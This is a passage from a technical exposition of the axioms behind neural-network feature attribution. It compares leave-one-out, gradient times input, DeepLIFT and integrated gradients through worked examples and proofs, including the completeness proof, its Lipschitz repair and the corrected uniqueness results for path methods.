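The first row is the saturation example from earlier. In x₁x₂, by contrast, removing either feature eliminates the whole output, so leave-one-out attributes all of it to each feature.

Leave-one-out makes both errors for the same reason, which is that it counts the interaction between the features twice. Define the interaction as

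I = F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0).

It measures how much the joint effect of the two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The leave-one-out attributions add up to

[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)] + [F(1, 1) − F(1, 0)] = [F(1, 1) − F(0, 0)] + I.

For min(1, i₁ + i₂), each feature alone raises the output by 1 and both together also raise it by 1, so I = −1 and the leave-one-out attributions sum to 1 − 1 = 0. For x₁x₂, neither feature has any effect alone, so I = 1 and the attributions sum to 1 + 1 = 2. With two features, leave-one-out gives the correct total only when I = 0.

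Gradient times input fails completeness for a different reason. Suppose we scale all the features together by α, as Sundararajan and colleagues did when they dimmed photographs. The attributions add up to the slope of the output at α = 1, but completeness requires them to add up to the total change in output between α = 0 and α = 1. For x₁x₂, the scaled output is α², which has a slope of 2 at α = 1 but rises by only 1. For min(1, i₁ + i₂), the slope at α = 1 is 0, although the output rises by 1.

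In a ReLU network with no biases, the output is proportional to α, so its slope equals the total change in output as α goes from 0 to 1. Gradient times input is therefore complete for a baseline of zero. Trained image classifiers usually have biases, and their scores level off as α increases. For a photograph whose score has levelled off, the gradient-times-input attributions add up to nearly 0, even though the score may have risen by almost 1.

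Rescaling the attributions can make them sum to the change in output for some functions, but not all. Halving them for x₁x₂ gives ½ and ½, the same as integrated gradients. But both attributions for min(1, i₁ + i₂) are zero, so no scaling factor can make them sum to 1.

### DeepLIFT and multiplication

DeepLIFT was designed to be complete, and it is complete for networks made of weighted sums and one-input nonlinear functions. It can lose this property when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Ancona and colleagues give the example

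h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂).

They use the Rescale rule for the ReLUs and the ordinary derivative for the multiplication. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the calculation goes as follows:

1. The output rises from 0 × 0 = 0 to 2 × 1 = 2.
2. The multipliers are ⅔ for ReLU(x₁ − 1) and 1 for ReLU(x₂), as in the network g of the previous section.
3. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the value of the other factor. This is 1 for the ReLU that receives x₁ and 2 for the ReLU that receives x₂.
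4. The attribution of x₁ is 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2, and the attribution of x₂ is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.

The attributions add up to 4, twice the rise in the output. The error comes from step 3, which gives each factor of a product such as x₁x₂ credit for the whole product.

Gates in recurrent networks multiply in this way. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients in these networks and did not produce meaningful results, so they advise against using this form of DeepLIFT there.

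According to kundajelab's documentation, the later DeepSHAP package has a rule for products that restores the correct total, and this rule comes from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. For a product of two factors, a Shapley split gives the same answer as the averaging rule in the 2016 DeepLIFT preprint. In the example, the first factor changes by 2 and the second averages ½, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × ½ = 1. The second factor changes by 1 and the first averages 1, so the attribution to x₂ is also 1.

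The total is now 2, as completeness requires. Integrated gradients also add up to 2 but assign 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, and we can't use completeness to decide which split is better.

Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, can cause a similar error. For example, if the output is max(x₁, x₂), it falls from 3 at the baseline (3, 0) to 2 at the input (1, 2). The derivative at the input is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so multiplying by the changes in x₁ and x₂ gives attributions of 0 and +2, although the output fell by 1. DeepSHAP avoids this by assigning the change of −1 to either the unit that was largest for the baseline or the unit that is largest for the input. The error can't occur if the values entering the maximum are all equal at the baseline, and according to the documentation, it hasn't been a noticeable problem in practice.

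### Does completeness imply Sensitivity(a)?

Completeness alone doesn't imply Sensitivity(a), because it constrains only the total of the attributions. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the credit could still go to a feature that didn't change. Sundararajan and colleagues say the implication holds, arguing that completeness assigns the whole difference in output to the feature that changed.

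A method that always attributes F(x) − F(x') to feature 1 and 0 to every other feature is complete and implementation invariant, but it fails Sensitivity(a). For F(x₁, x₂) = x₂, with input (5, 1) and baseline (5, 0), it attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, even though only x₂ changed.

Lundstrom and colleagues add the missing condition that unchanged features must get an attribution of zero. If the input and baseline differ only in feature i, completeness then implies aᵢ = F(x) − F(x'). Integrated gradients meet the condition because they multiply an average derivative by the feature's change, which is 0 for an unchanged feature. Sarpong and Commey list the condition separately as missingness, but leave it out when they repeat the claim that completeness implies Sensitivity(a).

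Together, completeness and missingness require much more than Sensitivity(a) does. They fix the sign and size of the attribution, so they rule out the −2 that gradient times input gave for x(3 − x) and the underestimate it gave in the gradual saturation example.

Adding Sensitivity(b) instead of missingness is not enough. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that some path methods are complete and satisfy Sensitivity(b) but still fail Sensitivity(a). A path method follows a route from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. The trouble arises when the route doubles back. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and take this route:

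| Step | Output before and after | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₂ from 0 to 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 to x₂ |
| Raise x₁ from 0 to 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 to x₁ |
| Lower x₂ from 1 to 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 to x₂ |

The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires. But the entire attribution goes to x₂, which has the same value at both ends, and none goes to x₁, the only feature that differs. A straight-line path can't produce this result because any feature with the same value at both ends stays constant along it.

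Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if F depends only on feature j, Completeness and Sensitivity(b) together force aⱼ = F(x) − F(x') and give every other feature 0. They see this as a sign that the axioms are too restrictive, and propose building attributions from very simple functions instead. In one version for two features between 0 and 1, each feature's attribution is the output averaged over all values of the other feature. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ at x₂ = 0.8, this gives 0.8 to x₂ but also 0.5 to x₁, which has no effect on the output, and that makes the axioms' restriction look more reasonable.

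Their objection has more force when we modify the axioms. Suppose we replace Sensitivity(b) with a local version, in which a feature gets 0 if changing it has no effect near the input. At x = 2, min(1, x) is flat, so the local rule requires 0, while completeness with a baseline of 0 requires 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a similar step function to prove that the local rule and completeness are incompatible. They conflict because the local rule depends only on the function's behavior near the input, while completeness depends on the total change in output from the baseline to the input.

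In some newer methods, the attributions' total refers to something other than the model's output. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) describes FAMPE, whose attributions sum approximately to the change in the loss (the error measure used in training) along a search path. The paper notes that this doesn't establish Sensitivity, because the end of the path usually differs from the input in many features rather than one.

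### What the total depends on

How informative a correct total is depends on the baseline. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a total of f(2) − f(0) = 1, but a baseline of 1 gives f(2) − f(1) = 0. The attribution of 0 in the second case means that the output is the same at 1 and 2, not that x is irrelevant to the model.

Two baselines can also give the same total but different attributions. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0). The output is 0 at both baselines, so the attributions sum to 1 in each case. Integrated gradients assign ½ to each input with the baseline (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with (1, 0), because only x₂ then changes.

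*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that if a method averages its attributions over several baselines, they sum to F(x) minus the average output at those baselines. In the one-ReLU example, averaging over baselines of 0 and 1 gives a total of 1 − ½ = ½.

When F(x') is close to zero, the attributions add up to nearly F(x), and a user can read them as shares of the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues say that most deep networks allow such a baseline, such as the black image for image models. This reading suits a classifier with 1,000 labels, since a network that rates them all equally likely gives each a score of 0.001. It suits a yes-or-no classifier less well, because a neutral score there is 0.5. If the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the attributions add up to 0.4, not 0.9. Bach and colleagues subtract 0.5 from the probability so that zero represents maximum uncertainty.

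But a low score doesn't guarantee a good baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero. With this picture as the baseline, the attributions would add up to the input's full elephant score, but they could include artefacts of the altered picture. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal.

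The total also depends on whether F is a probability or a logit. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which the logit is x₁ + x₂, a sigmoid turns it into a probability, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5:

| Input | Logit | Probability | Attribution of x₁, logit | Attribution of x₁, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 50 | almost 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| (100, 100) | 200 | almost 1 | 100 | 0.25 |

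The contribution of x₁ to the logit doubles, but its contribution to the probability halves. The probability can rise by only 0.5 from the baseline, and at the second input that rise is divided between x₁ and x₂. Shrikumar and colleagues find this misleading when comparing scores across inputs, so they compute attributions for the logit. Their package's documentation recommends the same for sigmoid and softmax outputs.

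Both choices are valid, since each set of attributions adds up to the change in its own output. A patient told that her risk is 90% will probably want attributions that add up to a change in that percentage. A researcher comparing the strength of the same evidence across thousands of DNA sequences has good reason to prefer the logit, which doesn't level off as evidence accumulates.

### Sums over some of the features

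Completeness checks only the sum over all the features. A doctor looking at a heatmap may care more about the total for one region of a scan, and may expect it to equal the fall in the score if that region were removed. Ancona and colleagues turn this expectation into a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

> the sum of aᵢ over S = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to their baseline values).

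Sensitivity-N is equivalent to completeness when N is the total number of features. Leave-one-out satisfies Sensitivity-1 because each feature's attribution is the change in output when that feature is removed.

Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 conflict. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sensitivity-1 requires an attribution of 1 for each feature, but Sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to sum to 1. For min(1, i₁ + i₂), Sensitivity-1 requires 0 for each, but the sum must again be 1. With two features, a method can satisfy both properties only if the interaction I is zero. In general, there are too few attributions to capture every joint effect. A model with 20 features has over a million subsets of features, each with its own effect on the output, but a method gives only 20 attributions.

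Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has two features that interact, which isn't quite right. The function x₁² + x₂ is nonlinear, but its features don't interact, and leave-one-out and integrated gradients both give the right sum for every subset of features. Gradient times input doesn't, since it gives 2x₁² to x₁ instead of x₁². Leave-one-out and integrated gradients can therefore fail Sensitivity-n only when features interact.

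In most networks, no attribution method can be right for every subset of features, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes. For each of 1,000 samples from each dataset, they drew 100 random subsets of each size they tested, from one feature up to about 80% of the features. They then calculated the correlation between the sum of a subset's attributions and the change in output when they set the subset's features to zero.

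Leave-one-out was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effects of many features. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods did equally well, with correlations close to the maximum for almost all subset sizes. That network behaved almost linearly, so each word's contribution depended little on the other words.

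A handwritten zero shows the difference between the individual and joint effects of pixels. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle of the digit, but leave-one-out did not. When the researchers removed pixels in order of attribution, the output changed faster at first with the leave-one-out ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with the integrated gradients ranking. The researchers suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, because the others still show that the space is empty, but removing several lowers the score.

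Like other deletion tests, these use unnatural images. In the digit images, background pixels had a value of −1 and strokes a value of 1, so setting a pixel to zero made it mid-grey instead of restoring the background. Doubling every attribution would also leave the correlation unchanged, so the test can't detect the kind of over-attribution that leave-one-out produces for x₁x₂.

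## How integrated gradients follows from the axioms

Every method examined so far breaks at least one of the three axioms. Integrated gradients satisfies all three if the model meets a mild condition. We can derive the method from the axioms in a few steps, although its inventors arrived at it another way.

### The method before the axioms

The idea is older than its use in neural networks. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, considered a firm that buys a good from abroad. Its spending equals the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The firm wants to divide this rise of 86 among the manufacturing department, which determines the amount, the procurement department, which negotiates the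 price, and the exchange rate, which neither department controls.

One option is to multiply each change by the derivative at the final values. For the amount, this gives 1 × 12 × 1.5 = 18. But the three results add up to 130.5, because each derivative assumes that the other two variables had their final, high values all along. Sun and Sundararajan integrate each derivative along a path from the old values to the new ones instead. If all three variables move in step, the attributions are:

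| Variable | Change | Using the final derivative | Integrating along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4 → 5 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Price | 1 → 12 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| Exchange rate | 1 → 1.5 | 30 | 15.1 |
| Total | 4 → 90 | 130.5 | 86 |

Economists call this the Aumann–Shapley method, after Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1974.

In November 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to neural networks to get around saturation. They had found that a photograph's score rose mostly while the image was still dark, so they looked at the gradients of dimmed copies, which they called interior gradients. They first displayed a separate map for each level of brightness, then added up the gradients from black to the full image. They named the result integrated gradients and credited both the economists' method and the 2011 paper.

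Given "the shareholders claimed more", the language model assigned a probability of 0.5307 to "than" as the next word. Integrated gradients gave "more" an attribution of 0.6609, a clue that the plain gradient had missed. The attributions of the four words added up to 0.5322, close to the model's probability for "than".

The group already knew in 2016 that the attributions add up to the change in output and don't depend on the network's implementation, but they presented these properties as advantages of the method, not as reasons for its form. They also considered the method easy to implement, since a programmer only has to call a standard gradient function in a loop. They could only speculate that dimmed copies help explain the original image because ReLUs switch on one after another as the image brightens from a black baseline, so the full range of brightness should include most of the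 events that contribute to the score.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", from March 2017, reversed the order of the argument by starting with sensitivity and implementation invariance and presenting integrated gradients as a method designed to satisfy them. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog from the same month, treats attribution as a problem of causal inference, which is difficult in a complex system even when we know exactly how the inputs determine the output.

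Sun and Sundararajan's 2011 list of axioms included neither Sensitivity(a) nor implementation invariance, and completeness was then part of the definition of an attribution. The Google group therefore had the method before it proposed the two fundamental axioms. This doesn't affect whether the derivation is valid, but it means we shouldn't treat the method's success on these axioms as an independent test.

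### From the axioms to an integral

Implementation invariance suggests ignoring the hidden units and using only the outputs or derivatives of F. Lundstrom and colleagues later gave a stronger reason to use derivatives. They considered methods that satisfy Sensitivity(b) and linearity, which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. If F is differentiable, the attribution that such a method gives feature i depends only on the input, the baseline and the partial derivative of F with respect to that feature.

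Sensitivity(a) then tells us where to look at the derivative. One point isn't enough, since min(1, x) is flat at x = 2, and neither is any fixed set of points. For example, ReLU(x − 0.6) − ReLU(x − 0.8) rises from 0 to 0.2 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its derivative is 0 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. However many points we choose, some function rises only in the gaps between them. We therefore need the derivative over the whole stretch from baseline to input, which means taking an integral. (Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points, so in practice completeness holds only approximately.)

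If the model has only one feature, the integral of the derivative from x' to x is F(x) − F(x'), so the attribution can't be zero when the output has changed. With several features, we also have to choose values for the others as feature i changes. Leave-one-out holds them at their input values, so it gives both features an attribution of 0 for min(1, i₁ + i₂) at (1, 1).

Integrated gradients moves all the features together along a straight line. In this example, the line runs through the points (α, α) from α = 0 to α = 1, and the output rises until α = ½. Both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so each feature gets ½. The total is now correct because both integrals follow the same path, which counts each part of the rise once.

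Leave-one-out already satisfies Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance, so the reason to compute every feature's attribution along the same path from the baseline to the input is to satisfy completeness as well. The straight line is the simplest such path, though attributions computed along other paths also satisfy the three axioms.

Completeness is also why the derivative keeps its sign. Averaging its absolute value instead would still satisfy Implementation Invariance and Sensitivity(a), but not Completeness. For x(3 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, x would get an attribution of 2.5, because the fall after the peak would be added to the rise instead of subtracted from it. The signed integral gives 2, the actual change in the output.

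### The formula

The integrated gradient of feature i is

> IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x')) dα.

The point x' + α(x − x') lies a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, it is the photograph dimmed to a fraction α of its original brightness. The integral is the average of the partial derivative over all these points, because α runs over an interval of length 1.

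The factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is the feature's change from the baseline. A derivative measures the change in output per unit change in the feature, so multiplying it by this factor gives a change in output. In a linear model, the derivative is the same everywhere, and the formula reduces to the coefficient times the feature's change.

A feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however large its derivative is, because xᵢ − x'ᵢ is zero. The attribution explains the change in output, and a feature that stayed the same can't have caused that change. It can still affect the attributions of other features. For the function x₁x₂ with baseline (3, 0) and input (3, 1), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 3. If x₁ were 1 in both the baseline and the input, x₂ would get only 1.

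The line also has to start at the chosen baseline. Economists usually divide costs starting from zero demand. Following that convention here would mean computing attributions for both the input and the baseline relative to zero, then subtracting the baseline's attributions from the input's. Sun and Sundararajan warn that this amounts to following a path from the baseline to zero and then from zero to the input. For x₁x₂ with baseline (1, 0) and input (1, 1), the subtraction gives ½ − 0 = ½ to each feature, even though x₁ hasn't changed. The direct line gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

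### Proof of the axioms

To prove completeness, let φ(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line:

φ(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')).

Then φ(0) = F(x') and φ(1) = F(x). The proof has three steps:

1. As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x'ᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope of φ is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with each derivative taken at the current point on the line.
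2. Integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. On the right, the integral of each feature's term is its integrated gradient, so the right side becomes IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ.
3. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a function's slope gives its total change. The left side is therefore φ(1) − φ(0) = F(x) − F(x').

The attributions therefore add up to F(x) − F(x'), as completeness requires.

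Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness, because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ gives every unchanged feature an attribution of 0. Sensitivity(b) holds because a feature with no effect has a derivative of 0 at every point on the line.

Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only the network's partial derivatives, and equivalent networks have the same partial derivatives wherever those derivatives exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the same short arguments for completeness, Sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance.

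### Three worked examples

The first example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The line from the baseline to the input is x = 2α, with α going from 0 to 1. The derivative is 1 until x reaches 1, at α = ½, and 0 after that, so its average along the line is ½. The integrated gradient is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The second example uses the functionally equivalent networks on which DeepLIFT gave two different answers:

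- f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the line consists of the points (3α, α). In f, the input to the outer ReLU is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, which is positive only when α is above ½. The derivatives are therefore (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second, and average (½, −½). Multiplying these averages by the changes in the two inputs, 3 and 1, gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5).

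In g, the inner ReLU(x₁ − 1) switches on at α = ⅓, before the output of f changes. But ReLU(x₂) is larger until α = ½, so the input to the outer ReLU is negative and it stays off until then. After that, the derivatives are again (1, −1), so the attributions for g are also (1.5, −0.5).

This also shows where DeepLIFT went wrong. The input to the outer ReLU of g starts at 0, falls to −⅓ and then rises to 1. DeepLIFT compares only the two endpoints, so it treats the unit as if it were on throughout. Integrated gradients account for the dip because they use the derivative at every point on the line.

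The third example is the product ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂), with the same baseline and input. The first factor is 0 until α = ⅓, so both derivatives are 0 up to that point. After that:

- The derivative for x₁ is the value of the other factor, α. Its integral from ⅓ to 1 is ½ × (1 − 1/9) = 4/9, so x₁ gets 3 × 4/9 = 4/3.
- The derivative for x₂ is 3α − 1. Its integral from ⅓ to 1 is 2/3, so x₂ gets 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

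The attributions add up to 2, the correct total. x₂ gets less than x₁ because the other factor is still 0 during the first third of x₂'s rise, so that part of the rise has no effect on the output.

### What the proof assumes

Step 3 of the proof uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, which doesn't hold for every function. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that F is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of zero length (or, with more features, zero area or volume), but this condition is too weak to guarantee that the theorem holds. For example, a function that equals 0 below x = 1 and 1 from there on has a derivative of 0 everywhere except at the jump. Its output rises by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but the integrated gradient is 0.

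The 2017 paper also required F to be continuous, which excludes jumps. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, pointed out that this still isn't enough, and named the Cantor function as a counterexample. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its construction goes as follows:

1. On the middle third of the interval, from ⅓ to ⅔, set the function to ½.
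2. Two pieces remain. On the middle third of the left piece, set it to ¼, and on the middle third of the right piece, set it to ¾.
3. Four pieces remain. Set the function to ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞ on their middle thirds, and continue in the same way forever.

The flat stretches have a total length of 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, the length of the whole interval. At the remaining points, continuity determines the function's value. *Shape Analysis, Lebesgue Integration and Absolute Continuity Connections* (2019) proves that the derivative is 0 on the flat stretches and doesn't exist at the remaining points. Since those points have a total length of zero, they contribute nothing to the integral.

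With baseline 0 and input 1, the integrated gradient of the Cantor function is therefore 1 × 0 = 0, although the output rises by 1. This violates completeness and Sensitivity(a), the axiom that plain gradients also fail. Integrated gradients need a stronger condition on F to guarantee either axiom.

The missing condition is absolute continuity of the output along the line. This means the output can't change much over a small total length, even if that length is split into many separate pieces. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, over any finite set of non-overlapping intervals with total length below δ, the absolute changes in the output add up to less than ε.

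The Cantor function fails this test. After ten rounds of the construction, 1,024 pieces remain, with a total length of about 0.017, and the function's entire rise from 0 to 1 still happens on them. Further rounds make the total length as small as we like, but the rise stays at 1. If a function is absolutely continuous, integrating its derivative always gives its total change, so step 3 is valid.

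Lerma and Lucas give a corrected proof with a condition that is easier to check. They require F to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the difference between its outputs at any two inputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between those inputs. This implies absolute continuity along a straight line. The Lipschitz condition is stronger than necessary. For example, the square root of x isn't Lipschitz on the interval from 0 to 1, because it is infinitely steep at 0, but its integrated gradient from 0 to 1 is still 1.

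Ordinary networks satisfy the Lipschitz condition along the line between any two inputs. A ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so its K is 1, and a weighted sum has a K that depends on its weights. When one layer feeds another, their K values multiply, so layers with K = 2 and K = 3 together have a K of at most 6. Sigmoid, softmax and max-pooling layers also have a finite K. The products in an attention layer get steeper as the numbers being multiplied grow, but those numbers stay bounded on the finite line between two inputs, so K is finite there too.

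The chain rule in step 1 also requires F to be differentiable at almost every point on the line. This doesn't follow from differentiability almost everywhere in the input space, because a line has zero area and could lie entirely on a kink, as it did for max(x₁, x₂) with equal inputs. Even then, the computed attributions should add up to the right total, because the values that automatic differentiation returns satisfy a chain rule along curves for a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks, according to *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026).

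A trained network is unlikely to compute the Cantor function, so the gap in the original proof matters little for ordinary networks. Jumps in a model's output are a more realistic problem. A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere and integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to every feature, whatever the tree predicts. The same happens in a network that rounds every value in one of its layers, if every path from the inputs to the output passes through that layer.

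## What the three axioms leave undecided

Integrated gradients satisfy all three axioms for ordinary networks, but so do many other methods, including some whose attributions nobody would accept as an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that theirs "certainly isn't the unique method" to satisfy sensitivity and implementation invariance, and they argued for it with further axioms. That argument contained two errors, which other researchers later found and repaired.

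### Other routes from baseline to input

A path method can follow any route γ from γ(0) = x' to γ(1) = x, and integrated gradients take the straight one. The attribution of feature i is

> ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) × dγᵢ/dα dα,

where dγᵢ/dα is the rate at which feature i is changing at stage α of the route.

A path from the baseline to the input is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. Every monotone path gives a method that satisfies the three axioms, as long as F is well behaved along the path. Completeness holds by the same proof as for the straight line, and implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only the network's derivatives. Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness, because features with the same value at both ends stay constant along the path and get 0, so the one feature that differs gets the whole change in output.

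These methods can disagree completely. For x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), three monotone paths give:

| Path | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ½ | ½ |
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

If x₁ increases first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. Raising x₂ then takes the output to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. Lerma and Lucas show that, for this function, if we draw the path in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, x₁'s attribution is the area below the path and x₂'s is the area above it. A monotone path can divide the square in any proportion, so every split between (0, 1) and (1, 0) is possible.

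Paths that turn back can give even stranger attributions. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, the path goes clockwise around the edge of the square several times before taking the straight line. Each lap adds 1 to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂, so 100 laps give (100.5, −99.5), which still sums to 1. A method satisfies all three axioms if it uses this path only when both features differ from the baseline and uses the straight line otherwise.

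*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, given some further axioms, the choice of path determines the attribution formula. The three axioms leave that choice open.

### A method that ignores how the model works

A method can satisfy the axioms without following a path at all. Suppose we divide the change in output according to how far each feature has moved:

> aᵢ = [(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (xⱼ − x'ⱼ)²] × [F(x) − F(x')].

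(If the input equals the baseline, every attribution is 0.) The fraction is the feature's share, and it doesn't depend on F. The method runs the model twice, to find the total change, and learns nothing about what the model does with each feature. Yet it satisfies the three axioms:

- **Sensitivity(a):** if only one feature differs from the baseline, its share is 1, so it gets the whole change in output.
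- **Implementation invariance:** the method uses only two outputs of F, which are the same for equivalent networks.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

It also satisfies two more axioms from the 2017 paper, linearity and symmetry preservation. Linearity, the rule about weighted sums of models, holds because the shares are the same for every model. Symmetry preservation concerns two features whose values we can always swap without changing the output. If the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. They do here because both have moved the same distance from the baseline.

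This method breaks only one axiom on the 2017 list, Sensitivity(b), which requires a feature with no effect to get 0. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the shares are 9/10 and 1/10, so the method attributes 0.9 to x₁, which has no effect on F, and 0.1 to x₂.

A method could satisfy all three axioms and still just highlight the brightest pixels when applied to a photograph with a black baseline. Its heatmaps for "fireboat" and "elephant" would be identical except for overall scale and sign, whatever the network had learned. Sensitivity(b) ties each pixel's share to the model, whereas Completeness ties only the total. The 2017 paper introduces Sensitivity(b) only after presenting its method, but the axiom deserves more prominence.

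### What Sensitivity(b) and linearity add

Completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity together determine the attributions for any sum of one-feature functions. Each feature gets the change in its own term. These axioms don't determine how to attribute interactions between features. For 3x₁ + x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output rises by 4. x₁ must get the 3 from 3x₁, but the axioms don't determine how to divide the 1 from x₁x₂. Integrated gradients split it equally, giving (3.5, 0.5).

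Linearity also rules out Important Direction Gradient Integration, one of a family of methods described in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). These methods follow a path and divide each small change in output among the features, using weights that add up to 1. Important Direction Gradient Integration makes the weights proportional to the squared derivatives, so the attributions add up to the total change in output and any feature that the model ignores gets 0. But for x₁ + x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), both derivatives are 1, so each feature gets 2. Linearity requires (3, 1), because the method gives (3, 0) for x₁ alone and (0, 1) for x₂ alone.

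Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity leave too little freedom. They show that for any smooth model, a method that satisfies all three must give

> (gradient at a chosen point) × (change from the baseline) + a remainder,

where the remainder is the attribution of the model's curvature. They then bound the remainder and conclude that all such methods resemble gradient times input. The bound grows with the number of features and with the largest curvature, so it can be very loose for a photograph.

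It also assumes that a small change to the model's outputs can change the attributions only by a proportionally small amount. Integrated gradients, the best-known method that satisfies the three axioms, don't have this property, so the bound doesn't cover them. In an earlier example, adding a tiny ripple to x₁ + x₂ changed the attributions greatly, and a faster ripple of the same height would change them more.

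### The uniqueness claims and their repair

To support their choice of method, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

For the first claim, they relied on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. It assumes that costs never fall when someone demands more, and that nobody's share of the cost is negative. But a network's output can fall when a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed in 2022 that this difference invalidates the claim. Their counterexample is x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), along a path that makes a detour:

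| Step | Output before and after | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x₂ from 0 to 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 to x₂ |
| Raise x₁ from 0 to 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 to x₁ |
| Lower x₂ from 1 to 0 | 1 → 0 | −1 to x₂ |

The method that gives the attributions (1, −1) satisfies all four axioms. Because x₂ is 0 at both endpoints, it stays at 0 along any monotone path. Every monotone path therefore gives (0, 0), as does any average of monotone paths.

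The detour is still a path, so the counterexample works only if "path methods" means methods that use monotone paths. The formal definition in the 2017 paper doesn't include this restriction, but the surrounding text does, and Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the claim is true if we also allow averages over paths that turn back.

Lundstrom and colleagues' repair adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. This excludes the answer (1, −1), since x₁x₂ never falls when either feature rises. They proved that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a monotone path method or an average of several.

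The proof adds a linear function to the model. A smooth model's slope is bounded on a bounded region, so if the linear function is steep enough, the output of the sum never falls. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets us subtract the linear function's attributions afterwards. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, provided that the attributions exist and the paths don't run along the kinks. Sensitivity(b) is still essential, because the method that ignores the model also satisfies non-decreasing positivity. Each of its attributions has the same sign as the total change.

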